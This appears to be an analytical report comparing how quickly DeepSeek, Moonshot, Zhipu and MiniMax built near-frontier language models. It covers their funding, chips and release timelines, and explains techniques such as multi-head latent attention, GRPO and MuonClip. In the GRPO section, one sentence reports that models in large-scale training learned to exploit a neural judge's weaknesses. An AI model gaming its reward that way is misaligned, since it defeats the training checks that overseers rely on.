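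### High-Flyer's chips, money and engineers

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning computer models pick its trades. Liang Wenfeng co-founded it in 2015 and started buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, which acquaintances took for a quirky hobby, according to Fortune (2025). The fund already had a smaller cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, which dated from 2020, had 1,100 chips and cost 200 million yuan, according to Dataconomy. High-Flyer retired it after 18 months and budgeted 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) for a successor, Machine Brief reports.

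High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021 with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the year before the United States banned exports of the A100 to China. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company kept the price down. It chose a version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot and lacks the fast links between chips in Nvidia's DGX servers. Each server ran at 83% of the speed of a DGX and cost 60% as much. The network needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a DGX cluster of the same size, and the whole machine cost about half as much as that cluster. But the engineers had to write a lot of software themselves, including a program that combines results from thousands of chips while they keep calculating.

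High-Flyer didn't design this cluster for large language models. Many of the models it planned to train had fewer than a billion parameters, and its engineers later added direct links between pairs of chips to handle bigger ones. DeepSeek trained its best-known models, V2, V3 and R1, on H800s instead. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links, which Nvidia made to comply with the export rules and could sell to China until October 2023. The A100s were still very useful because they gave DeepSeek a cluster for experiments from its first day, which Mistral didn't have. DeepSeek also used them for early work on R1 with a smaller model.

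High-Flyer also funded DeepSeek's research from its R&D budget, according to The Edge Singapore, which put the fund's assets at around 60 billion yuan. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that they had once exceeded 100 billion. Most of a hedge fund's assets belong to its clients, so High-Flyer could spend only its fees and its own profits. Even so, a 1% annual fee on 60 billion yuan would bring in 600 million. Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), published two months before DeepSeek became a company, estimated that entering the field cost 50 million yuan and one training run about 10 million.

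DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, almost three years after its founding. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (杨, 2026). Nearly all the other investors bought into a partnership that Liang manages, so they have no votes in DeepSeek itself. Few other founders in the sample have had this much freedom to ignore investors.

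It is harder to tell how many of DeepSeek's staff came from High-Flyer. An and colleagues' paper has 52 authors, including Liang. Only two of the other 51, Xiao Bi and Haowei Zhang, are also among the 18 core contributors listed in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek probably inherited an experienced infrastructure team and recruited most of its language-model researchers afterwards.

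### How long DeepSeek took

| Starting point | Date | Time to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer builds Fire-Flyer 1 | 2020 | 4 to 5 years |
| High-Flyer builds Fire-Flyer 2 | 2021 | 3 to 4 years |
| High-Flyer announces a lab for artificial general intelligence | 14 April 2023 | 21 months |
| The lab becomes a separate company, DeepSeek | 17 July 2023 | 18 months |

Unlike xAI, DeepSeek was a public project before it was a company. High-Flyer openly committed to it in April 2023, three months before the usual founding date (Machine Brief gives both dates). Counting from the founding date gives 18 months, which is the figure to compare with other labs, but counting from April better reflects how long the language-model work took.

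High-Flyer had chips in 2020 and 2021, but there is little sign that it was trying to build a general-purpose language model then. Counting from either year would be like counting xAI's time from the year Musk first bought Nvidia chips for Tesla. DeepSeek gained equipment and experience from those years, so it is fairer to treat them as a head start than to count them as development time.

### From the first models to R1

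| Months since founding | Release | Parameters (active per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | DeepSeek Coder and DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | up to 67 billion (all) |
| 10 | V2, May 2024 | 236 billion (21 billion) |
| 17 | V3, December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) |
| 18 | R1, January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) |
| 29 | V3.2, December 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) |
| 33 | V4 Pro preview, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) |
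| 37 | V4 Pro, August 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) |
| 38 | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 552 billion (8 or 16 billion) |

DeepSeek's first large model was unremarkable. It scored 71.3% on MMLU in the company's own tests, between Mixtral and Grok-1, which both came out within a few weeks of it. V2 scored 78.5% in May 2024, below Mistral Large, but it was so cheap to run that it started a price war in China. An updated V2 reached eleventh place on Arena that July, ahead of every other open-weight model.

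V3 may have been DeepSeek's first near-frontier model. A model launched in December 2024 needed an ECI of about 131 to qualify, which was one point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Arena voters put it in the top ten, so it was very close to the threshold, either just above or just below it.

R1 is the safer choice because within days of its release it tied with o1 for third place on Arena, and Artificial Analysis gave it the second-highest score it had recorded, after o1's. R1 therefore very probably passed the near-frontier test and joined the leading group, both at 18 months. xAI took 23 months to pass the near-frontier test, with Grok-3.

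DeepSeek was also unusually quick to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model of its own. It previewed R1 in November 2024, two months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. xAI took five months and Mistral took nine.

### Many small experts

R1 used far less training compute than o1, if outside estimates are roughly right. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's compute at about a tenth of a speculative figure for o1. Four techniques account for much of the saving, and DeepSeek published all of them.

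The first was a new kind of mixture-of-experts. Grok-1 and Mixtral use two of eight large experts for each token, which allows only 28 possible pairs. V3 has 256 much smaller experts in most of its layers and uses eight for each token, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) notes. That allows about 400 trillion combinations, although V3 rules some out by keeping each token's experts on at most four servers. Small experts can specialise more narrowly, and the router can pick a set that suits the token without adding any arithmetic. Another expert processes every token, so the specialists don't each have to learn the same basics.

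The router in such models tends to overuse a few experts. If it picks some experts more often early on, they get more training and improve, so it picks them even more, and the chips that hold the rest sit idle. Most labs discouraged this by penalising uneven use during training, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to avoid most of that penalty. Each expert gets an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router picks. After every batch, the training program lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises that of underused ones.

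### Multi-head latent attention

The second technique saves memory. When a language model generates a new token, its attention layers use information from all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, a layer needs a "key", which it uses to calculate how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. The software stores these keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them at every step.

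With ordinary attention, V3's cache would store a key and a value for every attention head, each 128 numbers long. Each layer has 128 heads, which are separate units that weigh the earlier tokens differently, so each token would need 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, a single token would take up about 4 megabytes. A document of 128,000 tokens would take up about 510 gigabytes, more than six H800 chips can hold.

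DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), introduced with V2, stores a compressed summary instead. A learned matrix squeezes the layer's internal description of the token, h, into a vector c of only 512 numbers. Two more matrices can recover the keys and values for every head:

c = W_down h, key = W_K c, value = W_V c

In practice the software doesn't even need to rebuild the keys. A head judges relevance by multiplying the new token's "query", q, with an earlier token's key, and

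q · (W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q) · c

The software can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with all the stored summaries. But models usually record a token's position by rotating its keys and queries, which interferes with this shortcut. DeepSeek solved the problem by storing the position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. This brings the total to 576 numbers per token in each layer, instead of 32,768, and the 128,000-token document fits in 9 gigabytes.

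The Huawei engineers credit MLA with shrinking the cache by up to 93.3%, a figure that first appeared in DeepSeek's V2 report. The figure compares V2 with DeepSeek's older 67-billion-parameter model, which already saved memory by sharing keys and values between heads. Judging by the two models' dimensions, MLA and V2's smaller number of layers together cut the cache by about 82%. The rest came from storing each number in roughly 6 bits instead of 16, which other labs could do without MLA. The 82% cut is still large, and it doesn't seem to have reduced quality, since models with MLA did slightly better than models with ordinary attention in DeepSeek's own comparisons.

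A smaller cache lets each chip serve more users at once. It also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because a reasoning model generates a huge number of long answers during training.

V4 shrinks the cache in a different way, by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's. According to the company's Chinese announcement (DeepSeek, 2026), V4.1-Flash's cache is 437 times smaller than that of DeepSeek's first model.

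### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most labs in 2024 trained with 16-bit numbers. An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different values. If one number in a large table is unusually big, the scale has to stretch to fit it, and the small numbers all round to nearly the same value.

DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its group. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes groups of 128 numbers for the data that flows through the model, and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights. Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products, so V3's training software moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. The parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, including attention and the router, stayed at higher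 precision.

DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit numbers. The relative error stayed below 0.25%, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's techniques. The company didn't train V3 a second time at 16 bits, which would have used up the savings, so the exact loss of accuracy in the full-sized model is unknown, though the model's results suggest it was small.

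### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning method behind R1. In this kind of training, a right answer should be reinforced more strongly if the model usually gets the question wrong, which requires an estimate of how well the model was likely to do. The standard method, PPO, gets this estimate by training a second network, called a value model, to predict how well each half-written answer will turn out. That network is often as big as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and compute.

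GRPO asks the model the same question several times and uses the group's average as the baseline. If answer i earns a reward r_i, its score (the "advantage") is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If seven of the eight had been right, each right answer would have scored only +0.38.

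GRPO is cruder than PPO in some ways. Every token in an answer gets the same score, even the mistakes in an answer that turned out right. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO makes up for this by using many questions and many answers, which MLA and the small experts had made efficient to produce.

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to V3's base model without worked examples. Simple rules checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format. The team avoided using another neural network as the judge because, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, models in large-scale training learned to exploit such a judge's weaknesses. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. It learned to write long chains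 of reasoning without being shown any, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out the four steps that turned this approach into R1:

1. The team tuned V3's base model on a small set of readable worked solutions.
2. It ran GRPO on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, added other kinds of text and tuned the model on the resulting 800,000 or so examples.
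4. It ran GRPO again on all kinds of requests, this time with a learned judge of helpfulness and safety as well as the rules.

The team had also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through possible solutions like a chess program, but gave up on both. GRPO helps explain why DeepSeek could respond to o1 so quickly. Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song with proposing the method, which he and his co-authors published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

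### Liang on hiring and chips

Liang told Waves in 2023 that experience mattered less for a long-term project than ability, creativity and enthusiasm. In a second interview, in July 2024, he described V2's developers as recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years into their careers, none of whom had come back from abroad. He said MLA began as one young researcher's idea and took a team several months to get working. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's junior researchers earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

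DeepSeek took a different route from xAI and Mistral, whose founders had already trained large models at leading labs. Its record suggests that a new lab can do without people with that experience if it has a strong engineering team and time to experiment. However, Liang has an interest in telling the story this way, and most companies speak well of their own staff.

In a July 2024 interview with Waves, which the journalist Eduardo Baptista later quoted, Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise funds and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, half of it because of weaker model designs and training and half because of less efficient use of data. If he was right, DeepSeek's efficiency was at first a way to close a gap in know-how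 as well as to cope with a shortage of chips. By 2026 money had become a problem too, and rising computing costs were reportedly one reason for the funding round.

### What DeepSeek's technical reports can establish

Outsiders can check much of what DeepSeek writes. The weights are public, so anyone can count V3's experts, measure the size of its cache, or run the model on their own machines and repeat the benchmarks. Many other teams have used GRPO and found that it works.

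A report is much weaker evidence about things that leave no trace in the weights, such as how many chips the company owns, what failed experiments cost or where the training data came from. This applies to DeepSeek's figures for V3's GPU-hours and cost, which critics dispute, and to its answers to accusations that it trained on rivals' outputs. The reports also don't give a start date for the work.

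DeepSeek's individual benchmark scores may be accurate, but the company chooses which ones to publish. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and wrote in its report that V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

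| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 96% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |

CAISI has an interest in the result, since part of its job is to assess American AI against China's. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. The biggest gaps in the table are on tests with private questions. V4 Pro may have been trained on material resembling the public questions, or the private tests may measure skills it lacks. V4 Pro was near-frontier at release by DeepSeek's estimate but not by CAISI's.

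### V4's successors

DeepSeek had been falling behind before V4. An update to R1 in May 2025 scored 68 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points behind OpenAI's o3. That autumn, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, and in December Artificial Analysis ranked V3.2 second even among open-weight models.

DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August 2026. By then the smaller and cheaper V4 Flash had beaten the April preview of Pro in several independent tests, as Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) noted. Four weeks later DeepSeek replaced both with V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters to process each input token and 16 billion to generate each output token. DeepSeek promised a V4.1-Pro in its English announcement (DeepSeek (2026)), but its list of releases up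 to mid-November doesn't include one (DeepSeek (2026)).

Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, calculated that an AI agent rereading the same 500,000 cached tokens a hundred times costs 15 cents on V4.1-Flash at off-peak prices and $25 on Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek can charge so little partly because it has spent years shrinking the cache.

The model is far from the frontier on the newest tests. On 28 October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, which gives 60% of its weight to private questions or hidden answers. An updated V4.1-Flash scored 32, level with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). It did better on one demanding part of the index, in which the maintainers of real software projects set the standard for acceptable code, scoring 28%, the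 best result of any model whose weights were already public. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points on the old version to 12 on the new one. That fits CAISI's finding about private tests, although version 5 also puts more weight on long practical tasks, where the closed models may really be further ahead.

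## Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Moonshot AI, another Chinese startup, announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. By Moonshot's figures, k1.5 was almost as good as R1 at mathematics, but the company kept the weights private and few people outside China noticed the model. Eighteen months later Moonshot launched K3, which was bigger than any of DeepSeek's models and came within three points of first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

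Zhipu and MiniMax started earlier and were both training language models before ChatGPT appeared. They listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange within a day of each other in January 2026, which required them to disclose more about their histories than most private labs do.

| | Moonshot | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | March 2023 | June 2019 | January 2022 |
| Restart date | none | March 2023 | none |
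| First model trained from scratch | 7 months (first Kimi model) | 30 months (GLM-10B) | 3 months (abab 1) |
| Earliest possible near-frontier model | 22 months (k1.5) | 73 months, or 28 from restart (GLM-4.5) | 36 months (MiniMax-01) |
| Best-supported near-frontier model | 32 months (K2 Thinking) | 80 months, or 35 from restart (GLM-5) | 45 months (M2), doubtful |
| First leading-group model | 32 months (K2 Thinking) | 80 months, or 35 from restart (GLM-5), probable | none |

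The evidence for the earliest possible models comes mostly from the companies themselves. The best-supported ones also did well in independent tests.

### Moonshot's turn from users to models

Yang Zhilin and several colleagues founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023. Yang had already worked on large language models for years. He had co-written two well-known papers on language models that handle longer texts, and the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the family of models Zhipu still develops.

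| Months since founding | Release | Parameters (active per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Kimi chatbot, October 2023 | undisclosed |
| 22 | k1.5, January 2025 | undisclosed |
| 28 | K2, July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (33 billion) |
| 32 | K2 Thinking, November 2025 | about 1 trillion (32 billion) |
| 34 | K2.5, January 2026 | about 1 trillion (32 billion) |
| 40 | K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |

The Kimi chatbot's selling point was that it could read about 200,000 Chinese characters at once, enough for a novel or a stack of company reports. In March 2024 Moonshot began testing a version that could read two million. This capacity was difficult to engineer and very useful to students and office workers, but a model that can read a long document doesn't necessarily reason any better about it. Kimi's popularity is therefore weak evidence of how close Moonshot was to the frontier.

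Moonshot spent much of 2024 buying advertisements to attract users. It was competing with ByteDance, which had far more money and could promote its own chatbot on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In early 2025, DeepSeek's app overtook Moonshot's Kimi with hardly any advertising. Moonshot cut its marketing and concentrated on training stronger models, and from K2 onwards it published the weights of its flagship models. Epoch AI notes that several other Chinese labs turned to open weights after R1, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models. Releasing a strong free model was probably also a cheaper way for Moonshot to get noticed than advertising.

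k1.5 dates from just before this change. Moonshot reported 77.5% on AIME, the American school mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, and 96.2% on another set of maths problems, against 97.3%. A model launched that month needed an ECI of just under 132 to count as near-frontier. If k1.5 was as good as Moonshot said, it passed easily, 22 months after the company's founding. But R1's claim rests on Arena votes and outside tests as well as DeepSeek's own scores, and k1.5 has almost nothing of the kind.

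### How Muon trains a model

K2 was the first product of the new strategy. Moonshot trained it with Muon, an unusual optimiser, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its parameters. Most labs use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Muon is newer and treats each matrix (table) of parameters as a whole.

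For each weight matrix W, the training program calculates a gradient G, which shows how to change W to reduce the model's errors. Muon combines it with the gradients from earlier steps:

M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

where μ sets how much of the past to keep. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength:

M = U S Vᵀ

S holds the strengths, and U and V hold the directions. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so an update that simply followed M would go mostly into those few. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, which leaves O ≈ UVᵀ, so the model also learns from the weak directions. Splitting the matrix exactly would take too long, and Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications, the Newton–Schulz iteration, to get close to the same result. The weights then change by

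W_t = W_{t−1} − η(0.2 √max(n, m) · O_t + λW_{t−1})

η is the learning rate, λ shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and n and m are the matrix's dimensions. The square root keeps the typical change to a weight about as large as it would be with AdamW, whatever the matrix's shape.

In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon produced a substantially better model than AdamW with the same compute and amount of data. High-quality text is running short, so a method that gets more out of each token is worth some extra work.

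### How QK-Clip kept K2 stable

The trouble came from attention. It puts the products of queries and keys, called logits, through an exponential function, so a token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight.

When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model with ordinary Muon, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. Logits that large usually destabilise training. The model's error may jump (a "loss spike"), and sometimes the model never recovers. On a trillion-parameter model, such a failure could waste weeks of computing time on a large cluster.

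The existing remedies didn't suit K2. One was to cap the logits, but the queries and keys can still keep growing. Another was to normalise the queries and keys to a standard size, but that requires the full keys, which K2 never rebuilds during inference because it uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention.

Moonshot's answer, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each step, the training program looks up the largest logit in every head, S_max. If it exceeds a limit τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the program calculates

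γ = τ / S_max

and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. Suppose a head's largest logit is 400. Then γ is 0.25, the program halves both sets of weights, and the same logit would come out at 100. Only a few heads have runaway logits, so the program adjusts those and leaves the rest alone. It makes one exception for the key that stores each token's position, because all the heads share it. It leaves that key unchanged and shrinks the head's matching query by the full γ.

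Moonshot combined Muon with QK-Clip and called the result MuonClip. Early in K2's training, the largest logits hit the limit of 100, then came down and settled after about 30% of the run without any change to the limit. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

Moonshot didn't train a second trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip, so there is no direct proof that K2 would have failed without it. The runaway logits in the smaller model make trouble seem likely, though. Other developers have since adopted the method. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using QK-Clip to control the same growth in logits. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes support for MuonClip in a widely used training package, so a new lab no longer has to write its own implementation.

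### What K2 took from DeepSeek

Moonshot based the rest of K2's design on DeepSeek's V3. The two models have the same number of layers, the same kind of attention and the same number of active specialist experts per token. *Kimi K2* uses small-scale experiments to explain the main differences.

Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 while still using eight at a time. In its tests, a model that used one in eight of its experts needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach a given error as a model that used one in 48. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Doubling them would have reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased the computation needed to process a 128,000-token document by 83%.

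Moonshot also got more use out of its training data by having a language model rewrite good texts in different styles. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after training on the original texts ten times, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rewritten versions.

Moonshot's K2 came out less than seven months after DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek had published a design that worked at a large scale, so Moonshot could focus its experiments on improving it.

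### When Moonshot reached the frontier

K2 scored 65.8% on a test of fixing real software bugs. On 17 July 2025 it ranked fifth on Arena and first among open-weight models, based on only about 3,000 votes. But it wasn't a reasoning model, and it solved just under half of that year's AIME problems. The near-frontier line had also risen to an ECI of about 142 for a model launched in July 2025, ten points more than k1.5 had needed in January, because it now included the leaders' first reasoning models. K2 may well have been a better all-round model than k1.5 and still have fallen below that line.

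K2 Thinking, released that November, added reasoning. Artificial Analysis gave it 67 points, one behind GPT-5 and ahead of the best model from every lab except OpenAI. That score put it in the leading group and makes it the best-supported choice for Moonshot's first near-frontier model, at 32 months. The choice isn't certain, because the two indices weight their tests differently and the ECI line for that month was about 146.

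There is much less doubt about K3. It combines two new designs for moving information through the model with a very sparse mixture of experts, which uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. According to the launch post on Moonshot's product site, Kimi, these changes make training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. An early version of K3 also did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip programs. *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026) reported that K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Moonshot told The Straits Times only that K3 approached Fable's performance (*Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026), and acknowledged in its launch post that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 should still count as near-frontier even if every earlier result is discounted,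 in which case Moonshot's time would be 40 months.

### Zhipu before ChatGPT

Zhipu was founded on 11 June 2019, according to Digitimes. Its founders, Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, met in a Tsinghua University research group that ran AMiner, a search engine for academic papers.

Zhipu changed direction several times. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company committed to large models after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. It helped with Wudao 2.0, a Chinese research model with 1.75 trillion parameters, but training at that size was slow and expensive, so it went back to smaller models. In late 2021 it returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters and bought used graphics chips from game developers to save money.

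GLM-130B came out in August 2022 with open weights. According to slides by Zhipu AI, it had 130 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. It was a serious attempt at a model of GPT-3's class, but it came 27 months after GPT-3.

| Release | Date | Months since founding | Months since restart |
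|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 38 | |
| ChatGLM | March 2023 | 45 | 0 |
| GLM-4 | January 2024 | 55 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 73 | 28 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 78 | 33 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 80 | 35 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 84 | 39 |

Zhipu released its first chat model, ChatGLM, four months after ChatGPT. In *GLM*, a lecture on the models, Tang said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown that Chinese research was a generation behind. GLM-4 narrowed the gap in January 2024. It scored 81.5% on MMLU in Zhipu's tests, almost the same as Mistral Large a month later, and very probably fell just short of the near-frontier line for the same reason.

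### Which start date suits Zhipu

GLM-5 came out 80 months after Zhipu's founding and 35 months after ChatGLM. Zhipu is the slowest lab described so far if the count starts at its founding, but only three months slower than Moonshot if it starts at ChatGLM.

Other start dates are defensible. GLM-5 took between five and six years if counted from 2020, when Zhipu committed itself to large models, or a little over four if counted from late 2021, when it returned to 100-billion-parameter models. There is a good case for treating 2020 as the real restart, since that was when Zhipu changed from a company built around academic search to a language-model company.

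March 2023 is still the better starting date for comparing Zhipu with newer labs, because that is when it began competing to build a general assistant like ChatGPT. The date is slightly too late, since work on ChatGLM must have started before its release, so the true development time may be up to four months longer. Counting from March 2023 also leaves out Zhipu's large head start. By then it had trained staff, paying customers, the support of a university lab and a 130-billion-parameter model it had already built.

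Zhipu's years of training models before ChatGPT don't seem to have saved it much time. Moonshot was founded the month Zhipu released ChatGLM, with no models, chips or customers, and the best-supported date for its first near-frontier model is 32 months later. The comparison is rough, because the dates of both companies' first near-frontier models are uncertain and Moonshot's founder brought experience of his own.

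### The Entity List and Chinese chips

On 16 January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government accused them of helping to modernise China's military through advanced AI research. Under the notice, they need a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and officials are to refuse applications by default. In a statement translated by Geopolitechs, Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

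Zhipu released its two strongest candidates for near-frontier status, GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, after the listing, so the restrictions evidently didn't stop it. The company later told investors that it hadn't relied on items covered by the rules and expected no material effect. Outsiders can't easily check this, partly because Zhipu rents much of its computing from other companies. The listing may have done little extra damage, since Nvidia already couldn't sell its best chips to anyone in China. Zhipu might have moved faster without the listing, but we can't tell from its release dates.

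Zhipu has also turned to Chinese chips. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5* reported that Zhipu developed GLM-5 with domestically made chips, including Huawei's Ascend. "Developed" could mean that Zhipu pretrained the whole model on Ascend chips, only ran the finished model on them, or something in between. Pretraining is much harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. The announcement is good evidence that Zhipu could use Chinese chips for a model this strong, but weak evidence that it could have built one without Nvidia's.

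### GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and the gap to US labs

GLM-4.5 is an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters. Zhipu ranked it third in the world on an average of twelve benchmarks, with 63.2 points against 65.0 for the best model. It was also fifth on Arena in September 2025. To count as near-frontier, it needed an ECI of between 142 and 143. It reached that level if Zhipu's average was a fair summary of its ability, but Zhipu chose the benchmarks, and Arena measures only which answers people prefer. GLM-4.5 is therefore possibly Zhipu's first near-frontier model, 73 months after the company's founding and 28 months after its restart.

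In January 2026, on the day of Zhipu's stock-market listing, China Daily (2026) reported a stronger claim from Tang, that GLM-4.7 was in line with the leading international models. Yet Epoch AI also quotes him as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

He had an incentive to praise his own model on the day his company went public, but much less incentive to say that the Chinese industry was slipping. The remarks may also refer to different gaps, since Chinese labs can match released American models while falling behind in computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax together. His remark that the industry was slipping was closer to a forecast than a description of what had already happened. Epoch found that Chinese models' lag in general capability had stayed roughly constant up to April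 2026, although it thought the lag might grow as American companies built larger data centres.

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February, with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. The company compared the model's coding with Claude Opus 4.5's. Artificial Analysis gave it 50 points on its index, equal to the top score when the index was relaunched a month earlier. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* emphasized that GLM-5 came out within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 scored higher, and the time between releases doesn't measure a technical lag. In the same article, Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, cited Epoch's work and put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones.

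GLM-5 was the strongest open-weight model when it came out, so Longpre's range would put it just inside the six-month limit. It needed an ECI of about 150, equal to GPT-5's, and probably reached it. It was probably also in the leading group.

Zhipu then concentrated on programming and long tasks. GLM-5.2 raised the amount of text the model could handle from 200,000 to a million tokens, and in late June Caixin Global reported that it was second to Claude Fable 5 in Arena's web-page ranking. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) ranked it among the top open models, a more modest claim than the title suggests. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, tied with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, far behind the leaders. That gap partly reflects the change of tests, but it is more consistent with Tang's pessimistic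 remark than with his celebratory one.

### MiniMax's unclear founding date

TMTPost's *China’s MiniMax Poised for One of World’s Fastest AI IPOs* (2025) dates MiniMax's founding to December 2021, while DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* says early 2022. Yan Junjie, an executive at the computer-vision company SenseTime, set up MiniMax's legal parent in the Cayman Islands in June 2021, but the company took its first investment in December and began research in January 2022, with just over ten R&D staff.

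January 2022 is the most sensible start date, because the Cayman company seems to have done little before then. Counting from its incorporation would add seven months to every figure below.

| Months since founding | Release |
|---|---|
| 3 | abab 1, April 2022 |
| 16 | abab 5.5, May 2023 |
| 24 | abab 6, January 2024 |
| 36 | MiniMax-01, January 2025 |
| 41 | M1, June 2025 |
| 45 | M2, October 2025 |
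| 53 at most | M3, by June 2026 |

MiniMax was early to both models and chatbots. It launched an experimental companion chatbot in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and had about 100,000 users by the end of the year. For a long time afterwards, text was only part of its business. It built apps for talking to fictional characters and trained separate models for speech, video and music.

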